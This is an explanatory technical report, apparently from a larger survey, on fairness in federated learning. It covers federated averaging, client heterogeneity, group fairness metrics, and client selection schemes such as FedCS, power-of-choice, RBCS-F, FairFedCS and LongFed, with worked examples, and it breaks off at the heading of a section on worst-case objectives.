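# Fairness in federated learning: client selection, protected groups and worst-case objectives

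## How federated learning works and where unfairness enters

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate holders, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them and sends out an improved version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), where they described the clients as "a loose federation of participating devices".

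Federated learning is already used in commercial products. According to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), it trains every neural network that predicts the next word in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which amounted to more than 30 models in over a dozen countries. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, also list Apple and Meta among the companies with production systems. In medicine the appeal is a little different. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, points out that there may be many patients in total, but their records are spread across health systems that cannot easily pool them.

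Boutros also warns that federated learning can lead to unexpected imbalances in accuracy. A model can do well on average and still work badly for particular clients, or for people of a particular sex or race. The developer can easily miss such a failure because they never see the pooled data.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in the same 2016 paper. Training proceeds in rounds. For phone applications, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by researchers at 25 institutions, put the usual number between 500 and 10,000, spread over one to ten days. One round goes like this:

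1. The server picks some of the clients that are currently eligible. A phone is usually eligible only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, so that training does not get in its owner's way. A round typically uses 50 to 5,000 phones out of a population of at least a million.
2. The server sends each chosen client the current model, $w_t$, which is a long list of numbers.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data. It splits the data into small batches and, for each batch $b$, moves the model a short step in the direction that lowers its error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ is the loss (the measure of error) and $\eta$ sets the length of the step. It goes through all its data $E$ times.
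4. The clients send their new versions back. The server may stop waiting for stragglers once enough clients have reported.
5. The server averages the versions it has received, weighting each by the number of examples behind it, and the result is the model for the next round.

If $S_t$ is the set of clients that reported and $n_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ holds, the last step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

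McMahan and colleagues' pseudocode computes each client's weight by dividing its number of examples by the total across all clients. These weights sum to one only when every client takes part, so the server must rescale them when it uses a subset.

Clients take many local steps between messages to reduce communication, since phones have fast processors but slow uplinks. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with a baseline in which clients take a single step and report back.

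### What the average minimises

Write $F_k(w)$ for the local loss, the average error of model $w$ on client $k$'s own data. FedAvg aims at

$$\min_w \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k F_k(w), \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{n},$$

where $K$ is the number of clients and $n$ the number of examples they hold between them. This is the ordinary average loss over all $n$ examples, regrouped by client. Every example counts once, and so clients count in proportion to their size.

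Suppose two clients have 900 and 100 examples, so their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the model is a single number $w$. The large client's data fit best at $w = 0$ and the small client's at $w = 1$, with losses $F_1 = w^2$ and $F_2 = (w-1)^2$. If both train until they reach their own optimum, they send back 0 and 1, and the server averages these to 0.1, which is also the exact minimum of the objective. The large client then has a loss of 0.01 and the small one 0.81, but the weighted average is only 0.09. Moving the model to 0.5 would give both clients a loss of 0.25, but it would also raise the average to 0.25, so the model would look worse when judged by its average loss.

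The real imbalance can be larger than nine to one, because when every client makes the same number of passes over its data, a client with more examples also takes more local steps. With batches of ten, the large client takes 90 steps per pass and the small one takes 10. Early in training, when each step moves the model about equally far, the large client's model moves about nine times as far as the small client's, and the server then gives it nine times the weight.

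Whether this is unfair depends on what the clients are. If they are hospitals and the examples are patients, giving the two hospitals equal weight would make each patient in the small one count nine times as much as a patient in the large one, which is hard to defend as a general rule. If they are phones, the 900 examples may all come from one person who types a lot, and it is not at all obvious why that person's habits should determine the model for everyone else.

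### Phones, hospitals and the differences between clients

Researchers call the phone kind of federation cross-device and the institutional kind cross-silo. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, put the number of clients at up to millions in one and usually within a hundred in the other. The contrast goes well beyond size, as Avent and colleagues describe it:

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
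|---|---|---|
| Typical clients | Phones, other small devices | Hospitals, banks, regional data centres of one firm |
| Availability | A fraction at any time, often following day and night | Nearly all clients, nearly always |
| Identity | Server cannot address a particular client | Server knows each client by name |
| Participation in one training task | Probably once | Possibly every round |

The number and type of clients determine which remedies are practical. A rule that evens out how often each client takes part needs a record of each client, which is easy to keep for twenty hospitals but nearly impossible for ten million phones that each take part once. A hospital also holds the data of thousands of people, so treating hospitals alike is not the same as treating patients alike. Treating phones alike comes closer to treating people alike, but Avent and colleagues note that the assumption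 of one person per device often fails, especially outside Western countries.

Most fairness researchers assume that clients hold the same kind of information about different people, as when several banks train a joint fraud detector. Clients that hold different information about the same people, such as a bank and a shop with the same customers, need a different training procedure.

Clients differ in the data they hold and in their hardware and connections, and the word for all of this is heterogeneity. Differences in data take several forms, which Avent and colleagues sort by what varies:

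- the inputs, as when people write the same words with different slants and stroke widths
- the mix of correct answers, since kangaroos turn up in photographs from Australia and hardly anywhere else
- the look of things with the same label, such as houses around the world
- the right answer to the same input, as when two people would finish a sentence differently
- the sheer amount of data.

How clients differ matters for fairness. If the right answer to a given input is the same for every client, one model can in principle suit them all, and a badly served client may only need more weight or more training. But no single model can satisfy two clients that need different answers to the same input, such as the clients at 0 and 1 above.

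Heterogeneity can also be mild. In *Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues trained a model across the Danish and Norwegian patient registries. They scored it by how reliably it ranks patients who died above patients who survived, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Norwegian patients, the shared model scored 0.791 and a model trained only on Norwegian data scored 0.802. The uncertainty intervals overlap heavily, so the shared model may be no worse for Norwegian patients, but there is no sign that it is better. A model trained only on Danish data also scored 0.791 on the Norwegian patients. One would expect this if the Danish data had the most influence on the shared model, but two registries and such small differences are not enough to confirm it.

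### Where unfairness enters

Clients are chosen before any averaging, and the choice can be biased without anyone intending it. Avent and colleagues list several ways this can happen. Phones qualify for training when they are charging, so the time at which they train correlates with their owners' work shifts. If the server keeps the results that arrive first, it over-represents newer, faster phones and therefore richer owners. The bias can also favor people one might expect it to disadvantage, such as night-shift workers, whose phones are more likely to be selected when few others are online. People without a suitable device never enter the training data, though they may encounter the finished model elsewhere.

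*Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* (Shi, Yu and Leung, 2021) describes selection schemes that deliberately admit only clients above some threshold of speed or bandwidth, so a client with a consistently poor connection may never take part. Even with random selection, a selected client can still miss rounds because of a low battery or an unstable network, as *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) observes. If the small client in the example above reports only every other round, the model swings between 0.1 and 0, and the client's weight averages 5% instead of 10%, although the stated objective has not changed. Client-selection rules aim to address this problem by controlling which clients send updates in each round, so that none has too low a participation rate (the share of rounds in which the server chooses it).

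Even if every client participated, the weights $p_k$ would still determine how much each client's loss counts. Shi and colleagues note that the server minimises loss under one particular mixture of the clients' data distributions, which may represent some clients poorly. Objectives for client-level fairness change what training minimises, so that the model performs similarly across clients or as well as possible for the worst-off one. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh proposed the worst-case version, agnostic federated learning (AFL), in 2019.

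A model can be equally accurate for every client and still discriminate between groups of people. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 patients, 80 from one ethnic group and 20 from another, and the model is right about 90 patients in each hospital. If all ten mistakes in each hospital fall on the smaller group, the model is right about everyone in the larger group but only half of the smaller one. Group-fairness methods limit such differences between protected groups, wherever their data are held. A protected group consists of people who share an attribute, such as sex or race, on the basis of which discrimination is prohibited or suspect.

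Papers use fairness terms differently. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and Sheng, 2025) uses "client-level fairness" for equitable participation, which this report treats under client selection. This report uses the term for how well the model performs for each client. Papers also discuss "contribution fairness", which means rewarding clients in proportion to what they add to the model, so that competitors cannot benefit without contributing. This report does not cover contribution fairness.

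### Measuring the gap between groups

Group fairness has to be measured as a number. Suppose a model gives each person a yes-or-no prediction $\hat{Y}$, where 1 is the favourable answer, such as approval for a loan. Let $Y$ be the true outcome (1 if the person would repay) and $A$ the person's group.

Demographic parity requires the model to give favourable predictions at the same rate in every group. The demographic parity gap is the highest rate minus the lowest:

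$$\Delta_{DP} = \max_a \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - \min_a \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a).$$

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as an alternative, compares only people with the same true outcome. Those who would repay should have the same chance of approval whatever their group (equal true positive rates), and so should those who would default (equal false positive rates). The equalized odds gap is the larger of the two differences:

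$$\Delta_{EO} = \max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \Big[ \max_a \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=y) - \min_a \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=y) \Big].$$

Both formulas follow Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the documentation of a widely used software library. For an example, take 100 loan applicants from each of two groups. In group a, 60 would repay; in group b, 30 would. Compare three ways of lending:

| | Loans to a | Loans to b | True positive rate, a / b | False positive rate, a / b | $\Delta_{DP}$ | $\Delta_{EO}$ |
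|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary model | 58 | 28 | 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Perfect foresight | 60 | 30 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 / 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Equal quotas | 45 | 45 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0 / 0.21 | 0 | 0.25 |

Closing the gap on one fairness measure does not guarantee closing it on another. The ordinary model identifies 54 of the 60 good borrowers in group a but only 21 of the 30 in group b. Perfect foresight closes the equalized odds gap but leaves the demographic parity gap unchanged. The quotas close the demographic parity gap but not the equalized odds gap, because they turn away 15 good borrowers in group a and lend to 15 people in group b who will default.

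Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for two reasons. It rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups' true outcome rates differ. It also allows a lender to choose applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. They note that this can happen without ill will when there is little training data from one group. In a federation, skewed client selection can easily cause this shortage.

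Equalized odds measures errors against recorded outcomes, which may themselves be biased. If the "good employees" in a firm's files are the people whom biased managers promoted, a model can satisfy equalized odds perfectly and still pass on the bias. Fairlearn's guidance is to consider demographic parity when the data are known to be biased, and equalized odds when the historical data are reliable and both kinds of error matter about equally. Equal opportunity, a looser criterion, compares only true positive rates and suits cases where wrongly refusing a loan does much more harm than wrongly granting one.

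Published figures need careful reading because the definitions vary. *FairBalance* (2021) describes a metric that averages the differences in true and false positive rates. The ordinary model above would score 0.10 on this metric, half its equalized odds gap. Either gap can also be local, measured within one client's population, or global, measured over all clients together, and *FedFACT* (2025) includes this distinction in its definitions.

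## Choosing which clients send updates

### Clients that never qualify

A server can choose only among clients that qualify. Phones usually train only on unmetered wi-fi, so an owner with no wi-fi at home may never contribute an update. A cheap phone may be permanently excluded because it lacks the memory for the model or can't finish training before the round ends. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Németh, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) adds lost connections and excessive energy use to the reasons phones don't take part.

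Even among phones that qualify, few take part. Based on the ranges for phone applications in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, the survey led by Kairouz and McMahan, a small training task has 500 rounds of 50 phones each, so at most 25,000 different phones can take part. If a million phones have signed up, at least 97.5% of them contribute nothing. This would do little harm if the missing phones resembled the rest, but they probably don't, because charging habits follow work shifts and phone speed follows income.

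Clients that fail after the server has picked them lose influence on the model. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Stochastic Client Selection for Federated Learning with Volatile Clients*. Favouring reliable clients gets the server more updates per round, but biases the model towards those clients' data. Their scheme, E3CS, adjusts each client's chance of selection during training. It reached a given accuracy up to twice as fast as earlier schemes and matched their final accuracy.

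Giving weak devices less work can widen the pool of clients. Németh and colleagues describe Federated Dropout, in which clients train a smaller version of the network. It cut the data sent to clients 14-fold, the data they sent back 28-fold and their computation 1.7-fold. In a similar method, HeteroFL, the largest model had 250 times as many parameters as the smallest. Giving half the clients the smallest model and half the largest produced about the same accuracy as giving everyone the largest. *Towards Vox Populi in Federated Learning* proposes that well-equipped clients form coalitions with weak ones so that the weak ones can take part.

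Selection rules cannot help people whose devices never qualify to take part in training. Experiments comparing these rules typically simulate 30 to 100 clients, all of which already qualify.

### Random draws, fastest first and highest loss first

The plainest selection rule is a lottery in which clients with more data have better odds:

1. The server computes each client's share of the data, $p_k$.
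2. It draws $m$ clients with those probabilities, returning each to the pool before the next draw, so the same client can come up twice.
3. The drawn clients train, and the server takes a plain average of their models.

The draw already accounts for size, so the server must not weight by size again. Averaged over many draws, the result equals what all the clients together would have produced:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k \in S_t} w^{k}_{t+1}\Big] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, w^{k}_{t+1}.$$

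Unbiased random selection does not guarantee that every client is chosen. With 100 equally likely clients and three independent draws per round, the chance that a particular client has not been chosen after 50 rounds is $0.99^{150}$, or about 22%.

Selecting the fastest clients first shortens training, because the server has to wait for the slowest client in each round. Németh and colleagues describe the best-known version, FedCS:

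1. Each client estimates how long it would need for the round.
2. The server admits only clients whose estimate is below a deadline.
3. Those clients train, and the server averages their models as usual.

FedCS could halve the time needed to reach a target accuracy. The drawback is that the same clients tend to win every time. Zaland, Awaysheh and colleagues (2025), in *Edge AI in Highly Volatile Environments*, simulated 50 clients with fixed speeds and picked the 20 fastest in each of 50 rounds. They measured how evenly the turns fell with Jain's index,

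$$J = \frac{\big(\sum_i s_i\big)^2}{N \sum_i s_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ is the number of times the server picked client $i$ and $N$ is the number of clients. The index is 1 when everyone has the same number of turns. Fastest-first selection scored 0.4, because the same 20 clients took every turn and the other 30 never had one.

Selecting the clients with the fastest processors can make the model less accurate, depending on how the data is spread across clients. In an experiment on classifying pictures of clothes, this method gave 80.5% accuracy, against 80.1% for random selection, when each client held a similar mix of pictures. When each client held only two of the ten kinds of clothing, selecting the fastest clients took 28% less time than random selection, but accuracy was 61.6% instead of 68.1%.

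Choosing the clients with the highest local loss works differently, since it gives turns to the clients that the current model serves worst. Cho, Wang and Joshi (2020), in *Client Selection in Federated Learning*, proposed a practical version called power-of-choice:

1. The server draws $d$ candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to their data, where $d$ is at least $m$.
2. It sends them the current model. Each candidate measures the model's loss on its own data and reports the number.
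3. The server keeps the $m$ candidates with the largest losses, and only these train.

When $d = m$, this is an ordinary random draw, and a larger $d$ favours clients with high losses more strongly. Sampling candidates also means the server doesn't have to collect every client's loss in every round.

In the earlier example, two clients have 900 and 100 examples and losses $w^2$ and $(w-1)^2$. If the server always picks the client with the larger loss and clients take short steps, it picks the small client when $w$ is below 0.5, which raises $w$, and the large client when $w$ is above 0.5, which lowers it. The model therefore settles near 0.5, although the ordinary objective is lowest at 0.1. The average loss is 0.25 instead of 0.09, and further training will not close the gap.

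Cho and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. They define the selection skew $\rho$ as the average excess loss of the chosen clients divided by the weighted average excess loss of all clients, where a client's excess loss is how far its loss lies above the lowest it could reach. Random selection has a skew of 1. In the example, at $w = 0.1$, choosing the small client gives a skew of $0.81/0.09 = 9$. After $T$ training steps, the average loss $F$ exceeds its minimum $F^*$ by at most

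$$\mathbb{E}[F(w_T)] - F^* \;\le\; \frac{1}{T+\gamma}\Big[\frac{A}{\bar\rho} + B\Big] \;+\; \frac{8L\Gamma}{3\mu}\Big(\frac{\tilde\rho}{\bar\rho} - 1\Big).$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the smallest skew that the rule can produce at any model, and $\tilde\rho$ is the largest it can produce when measured at the optimum. $\Gamma$ measures how much the clients' data differ, $L$ and $\mu$ bound the curvature of the losses, and $A$, $B$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The first term shrinks as training goes on and is smaller when $\bar\rho$ is larger. The second term does not depend on $T$, so more training does not reduce it. It is zero for random selection, and also when one model is best for every client ($\Gamma = 0$).

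The theorem is a loose guide to practice. It assumes strongly convex (single-bowl) losses, which neural networks do not have. Its $\bar\rho$ is the worst case over all models, which is 0 in the two-client example and makes the bound infinite. Only part of the bound's first term shrinks as the skew grows, so the bound does not guarantee a speed-up by a full factor of $\bar\rho$.

The experiments give a clearer picture. Cho and colleagues trained a classifier of clothing pictures across 100 clients with very different data:

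| Rule | Clients per round | Rounds to 60% accuracy | Computing time per round | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 234 | 0.36 s | 64.9% |
| Random | 10 | 172 | 0.43 s | 71.2% |
| Power-of-choice, $d = 6$ | 3 | 89 | 0.48 s | 76.5% |

With three clients per round, power-of-choice reached 60% accuracy in 2.6 times fewer rounds, and its final accuracy was almost 12 percentage points higher. Each round took a third more computing time, so the total computing time to 60% accuracy fell by about half, from 84 to 43 seconds. These gains underlie the summary claim of up to three times faster convergence and 10% higher accuracy, though the threefold figure comes from a synthetic dataset with ten candidate clients for each one selected.

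Favoring high-loss clients more strongly does not always help. A larger candidate pool $d$ helped when the clients' data were fairly similar, but six candidates worked better than a larger pool when the data were very different. A high loss can also mean that a client's labels are wrong, in which case the server would keep selecting clients with bad data. Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026), in *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, describe a dilemma in which leaving out clients with noisy or skewed data may help the model, but heavily biased selection may harm it.

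Asking candidates for their losses requires an extra exchange of messages. One variant avoids this by reusing the loss each client reported when it last trained. In *Bandit-based Communication-Efficient Client Selection Strategies for Federated Learning* (2020), Cho, Gupta and colleagues found that this variant did worse than random selection on synthetic data because the old losses were no longer accurate. They instead used a score that averages past losses, gives recent ones more weight, and adds a bonus for clients the server has not picked lately.

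### A guaranteed share of rounds

Neither fastest-first nor highest-loss selection guarantees any client a turn. *An Efficiency-boosting Client Selection Scheme for Federated Learning with Fairness Guarantee* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced RBCS-F (reputation-based client selection with fairness), which requires every client's long-run participation rate to be at least $\beta$. Let $x_t$ be 1 if the server picks a given client in round $t$ and 0 otherwise. The expected average of $x_t$ may temporarily fall below $\beta$, but it must be at least $\beta$ in the limit as the number of rounds grows. The server tries to make rounds as short as possible while meeting this requirement.

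The floor concerns the long run, but the server has to decide round by round. Huang and colleagues therefore keep a number for each client, called a virtual queue, which records how far the client has fallen behind its share:

$$Z_{t+1} = \max(Z_t + \beta - x_t,\, 0).$$

Each round adds $\beta$ to the queue, and each selection takes off 1. With $\beta = 0.2$, a client that misses five rounds and then gets a turn has this record:

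| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked? | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Queue after the round | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If the server picks this client every fifth round, the queue cycles between 0.2 and 1.0. If it picks the client only every tenth round, the queue grows by 1 every ten rounds, without limit.

Keeping the queues under control is enough to meet the floor. The update rule gives $Z_{t+1} \ge Z_t + \beta - x_t$. Adding this up over $T$ rounds, starting from zero, and dividing by $T$ gives

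$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t \;\ge\; \beta - \frac{Z_T}{T}.$$

If the queue grows more slowly than $T$, the last term goes to zero as $T$ grows, and the client's long-run participation rate is at least $\beta$. After $T$ rounds, the rate can fall short of $\beta$ by up to $Z_T/T$. For example, a queue of 1.0 after 50 rounds means a shortfall of at most 0.02.

The server also needs to know how long each client will take, which it finds out only by using the client. This is a bandit problem: the server must choose between trying clients it knows little about and returning to the fastest so far. Huang and colleagues model a client's time as a weighted sum of three things: how much of its processor is free, whether it must reload its data because it sat out the last round, and the size of the model relative to the client's bandwidth. The server estimates the weights for each client from that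 client's past rounds. It then subtracts a margin for uncertainty from the predicted time, so a client with a short record looks faster than its past rounds suggest and gets tried.

In each round, the server picks the $m$ available clients that minimise

$$V \cdot \max_{n \text{ picked}} \bar\tau_n \;-\; \sum_{n \text{ picked}} Z_n,$$

where $\bar\tau_n$ is the optimistic time estimate and $V$ sets how much speed matters compared with the queues. To solve this, the server considers each available client in turn as the slowest member of the round. It sets aside everyone slower, fills the places with the longest queues among the rest, and keeps the line-up with the best score.

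Suppose the server needs two clients out of three. Client A takes 1 second and has a queue of 0, B takes 2 seconds and has a queue of 0.4, and C takes 6 seconds and has a queue of 1.0. Choosing A and B scores $2V - 0.4$, and choosing B and C scores $6V - 1.4$. The server picks the pair with the lower score, so it includes the slow client C if $V$ is below 0.25. With $V = 0.5$, the server leaves C out until C's queue passes 2, which takes about ten missed rounds if the other queues stay the same.

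The same formula also tends to select slow clients in batches, because once the server has admitted one slow client, other slow clients add no extra time. Suppose eight clients are all 4 seconds slower than the rest, $V$ is 20 and $\beta$ is 0.15. If the faster clients have empty queues, the server won't select the eight slow ones until their queues reach 10 each, which takes about 67 rounds. They eventually get their guaranteed share, but a short training run could end before then.

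Huang and colleagues simulated 40 clients in four speed classes, the slowest taking four times as long to train as the fastest. The server picked eight clients per round for 500 rounds, with the floor set at $\beta = 0.15$. The floor therefore accounted for six of the eight places ($40 \times 0.15$), leaving two to be allocated freely. Rounds were shorter than with random selection but longer than with a version of FedCS that had a 3-second deadline and knew every client's expected time. Clients were selected fairly evenly when $V$ was small and unevenly when it was large, though FedCS was the most uneven.

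They then trained classifiers on pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and on small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). Random selection reached the highest final accuracy and FedCS the lowest, and RBCS-F did better with a small $V$ than with a large one. A larger $V$ puts more weight on speed, but too much weight could slow training overall. In two of the three CIFAR-10 settings, RBCS-F with $V = 20$ stayed ahead of RBCS-F with $V = 50$ throughout training because it needed fewer rounds, even though each took longer. In a separate test, they varied how equally clients were selected. More equal selection gave higher final accuracy, and the difference was larger on CIFAR-10, the harder task.

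In the speed simulation, each client was available with probability 0.8 in every round, whatever its speed. Real clients can be available much less often. A client that is online in only 5% of rounds cannot reach a floor of 15%, so its queue grows without limit and the server ends up choosing it nearly every time it is online. Queues also need a lasting record of each client, which phone applications usually lack.

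### Equal shares or earned shares

RBCS-F sets the same minimum selection rate for clients with excellent data and clients with useless data. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Client Selection for Federated Learning*, argue that clients who contribute more could reasonably find this unfair. In their method, FairFedCS, the queue grows faster for clients with better reputations.

After each round, the server estimates whether each client's update raised or lowered the model's accuracy. It uses an approximate Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a participant's contribution over all the groups it could join. A client with $a$ helpful and $b$ harmful rounds has the reputation

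$$r = \frac{a+1}{a+b+2},$$

so a newcomer starts at 0.5. In a round without a turn, the client's queue grows by $\epsilon r$, where $\epsilon$ is the fraction of clients that the server picks per round. The server ranks clients by $\sigma r + Q$, where $Q$ is the queue and $\sigma$ sets the importance of reputation, and it takes the top $m$. With four places for 40 clients, $\epsilon$ is 0.1. To keep its queue stable, a client with a reputation of 0.9 needs a turn in about 8% of rounds, and one with 0.3 needs a turn in about 3%. No client drops out of consideration altogether, so one with a bad start can recover.

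Shi and colleagues tested this with 40 clients, some of which had up to 45% corrupted data, on the same two picture datasets. Averaged over their six settings, the results were:

| Method | Fairness index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness-aware selection (FairFedCS) | 0.74 | 69.5% |
| FairFedCS with RBCS-F's constant queue growth | 0.59 | 68.8% |
| RBCS-F | 0.54 | 65.9% |
| Random | 0.54 | 67.3% |
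| Highest reputation only | 0.21 | 63.2% |

The paper's reported 19.6% gain in fairness is an absolute difference of 0.196 on its index, from 0.54 to 0.74. This index, which differs from the one Zaland and colleagues used, divides each client's number of turns by the quality of its data before comparing clients, so random selection, which gives clients roughly equal turns, scores only 0.54. FairFedCS therefore scores higher on a measure that assumes clients with better data should get more turns. The accuracy figures do not depend on that assumption. Most of the accuracy improvement over RBCS-F remains even with constant queue growth, which suggests that it comes mainly from ranking clients by reputation. RBCS-F was also 1.3 points less accurate than random selection, though the comparison leaves out training time, which RBCS-F was designed to reduce.

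Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Full Participation*, compare clients by their data instead of their merit. Their method, LongFed, combines two principles. In each round, the selected clients should stand in for everyone, so the server looks for a set $S$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j \in S} \lVert \nabla F_i(w) - \nabla F_j(w) \rVert^2 .$$

Each term is the distance between client $i$'s gradient (the direction in which its data would push the model) and the nearest gradient among the selected clients. If two clients' gradients lie within $\epsilon$ of each other, their participation rates over many rounds may differ by at most $\delta$. The server enforces this with two virtual queues per client, one for too many turns and one for too few.

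Client selection needs both principles. If the server followed only the first, it could always choose the same representative of each cluster of similar clients, and if it followed only the second, it could rotate fairly within one cluster and ignore another. Li and colleagues found something like the first failure in an earlier method, which kept selecting the same five clients out of 100 for nearly 250 rounds.

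They also modified three existing rules, including power-of-choice, to give clients equal turns. On CIFAR-10 this lowered accuracy for all three. On Fashion-MNIST it lowered accuracy for power-of-choice, made little difference to another rule, and slightly helped the one that had kept choosing the same five clients. LongFed was the most accurate of the methods compared and came close to the accuracy of training with all 100 clients every round. Choosing the clients took about half a millisecond of a round that lasted about two and a half seconds.

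LongFed's fairness rule does not help a client whose data resemble nobody else's, because there is no similar client to compare it with. Such a client depends entirely on the first principle, and with five places for 100 clients it may not be chosen. The method also starts with a round in which every client takes part, and the server has to see each client's gradient separately. Both requirements are much easier to meet with hospitals than with phones.

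Selecting clients partly by their privacy settings may give people who ask for more privacy less say in the model. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) studies clients that add random noise to their updates so that the updates reveal little about any one person. Each client chooses a privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more noise. The server sets selection probabilities according to both data size and budget, and this outperformed both unbiased and biased selection on three image datasets. The improvement came mainly from less noise, so the server presumably picks clients with small budgets less often.

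### When clients' speeds keep changing

Zaland and colleagues asked directly whether fair selection is worth its cost. Besides random and fastest-first selection, they tested two fair rules. RBFF divides a client's speed by one plus the number of turns it has had, and "RBCSF" subtracts a penalty for past selection. Despite the name, the latter is a simple score without Huang and colleagues' queues or time estimates. They ran every rule with fixed speeds and with speeds that changed at random each round. These are the results for clothing pictures when each client held only two kinds:

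| Rule | Accuracy, fixed speeds | Time (1,000 s) | Jain's index | Accuracy, changing speeds | Time (1,000 s) | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.1% | 18.5 | 0.97 | 63.4% | 17.6 | 0.98 |
| RBFF | 68.9% | 17.1 | 0.88 | 62.3% | 15.0 | 0.99 |
| "RBCSF" | 61.7% | 17.1 | 0.78 | 66.9% | 15.5 | 0.99 |
| Fastest processor | 61.6% | 13.4 | 0.40 | 63.5% | 14.0 | 0.96 |

Zaland and colleagues found that fair selection took somewhat longer than picking the fastest processors, but each of the two fair rules was faster than random selection in 17 of the 18 settings they tried.

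The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because most of the differences between rules are no larger than gaps that are probably due to chance. Random selection ignores speed, so it should do equally well whether speeds are fixed or changing, yet its accuracy differs by almost 5 points between the two halves of the table, and by more than 6 points on a dataset of handwritten characters. When every client held a similar mix of data and speeds changed, all the rules finished within 2 points of one another on each dataset.

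When the simulation drew every client's speed anew from the same range each round, even fastest-first selection chose clients almost equally often, because no client stayed slow for long. But a cheap phone is slow every day. For phones whose speeds differ in this lasting way, the fixed-speed results are probably the better guide. With fixed speeds, fastest-first selection never chose 30 of the 50 clients.

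### Selecting clients for group fairness

The rules so far all divide turns among clients without considering the people whose data the clients hold. To select for group fairness, a server would need to know how the model treats each protected group, but Németh and colleagues note that only the clients have access to the sensitive attributes. Clients could instead report a summary. In *Fair Client Selection in Federated Learning*, Bouzamoucha, Ktata and Zhioua (2025) propose selecting clients by fairness measures that each one computes on its own data, with a bandit method to balance these against accuracy and even participation.

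*Choose Wisely and Privately* (2026) makes the choice before training begins:

1. Each client counts how often the values of its features occur together, such as how many women received a loan, and adds noise to the counts to protect individuals.
2. From these tables, the server estimates the mutual information between features in the pooled data of any possible group of clients.
3. It scores each group of a fixed size by how useful its combined data are and by how far they avoid correlations that lead to group unfairness.
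4. It searches for the best group with simulated annealing, which tries random changes and occasionally accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one feature reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

The mutual information between two variables is zero when they are independent. Suppose one bank approved 40 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women, while another approved 10 of 50 men and 40 of 50 women. In each bank's records, the mutual information between sex and approval is 0.28 bits. In the pooled records, 50 of 100 applicants of each sex were approved, so the mutual information is zero. A server that examined the banks one at a time might reject both, although together they form a balanced training set.

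Compared with random selection, this method gave faster, fairer and more accurate training on four benchmarks, even when the random version also used adaptive ways of sampling clients or combining their updates. But it works by leaving some clients out completely, which RBCS-F's floor is designed to prevent. These might include clients whose customers most need a better model. The noise also affects small clients more, because the same amount distorts a count of 10 much more than a count of 10,000.

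### What equal turns leave undecided

Even when clients participate equally often, their influence depends on how the server weights their updates. In the earlier example, one client has 900 examples and the other has 100. If both take part in every round and the server weights their updates by size, the small client has 10% of the influence. If the server instead picks one client at random each round, with equal chances, and gives that client's update full weight, the small client supplies about half of the updates and has about half of the influence.

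Picking clients at unequal rates can also leave their average influence unchanged, if the server weights each update by the inverse of the client's chance of being picked. A client with one chance in ten then counts ten times as much when picked. This weighting makes the model jump more between rounds.

Equal turns also do not determine how well the model serves each client. When both clients take part in every round, the model still settles at 0.1, which suits the large client far better than the small one. In their paper on volatile clients, Huang and colleagues likewise distinguish fair selection from good-intent fairness, which means not fitting the model to some clients at the expense of others.

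Selecting some clients more often than others can make results more equal across clients. Cho, Gupta and colleagues simulated 30 clients and applied Jain's index to their losses instead of their turns. With one, two and three places per round, random selection scored 0.43, 0.29 and 0.66, while power-of-choice, which favours clients with high losses, scored 0.75, 0.89 and 0.91.

But clients can have equal losses without having low ones. In the simulation with one client selected per round, power-of-choice left most clients with a loss near the average. The variant that scores clients by their past losses had a lower index, 0.61, but it brought most clients to the lowest losses and also improved on random selection for the worst-off client.

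## Training for the worst-off client

### Which population is the model for?

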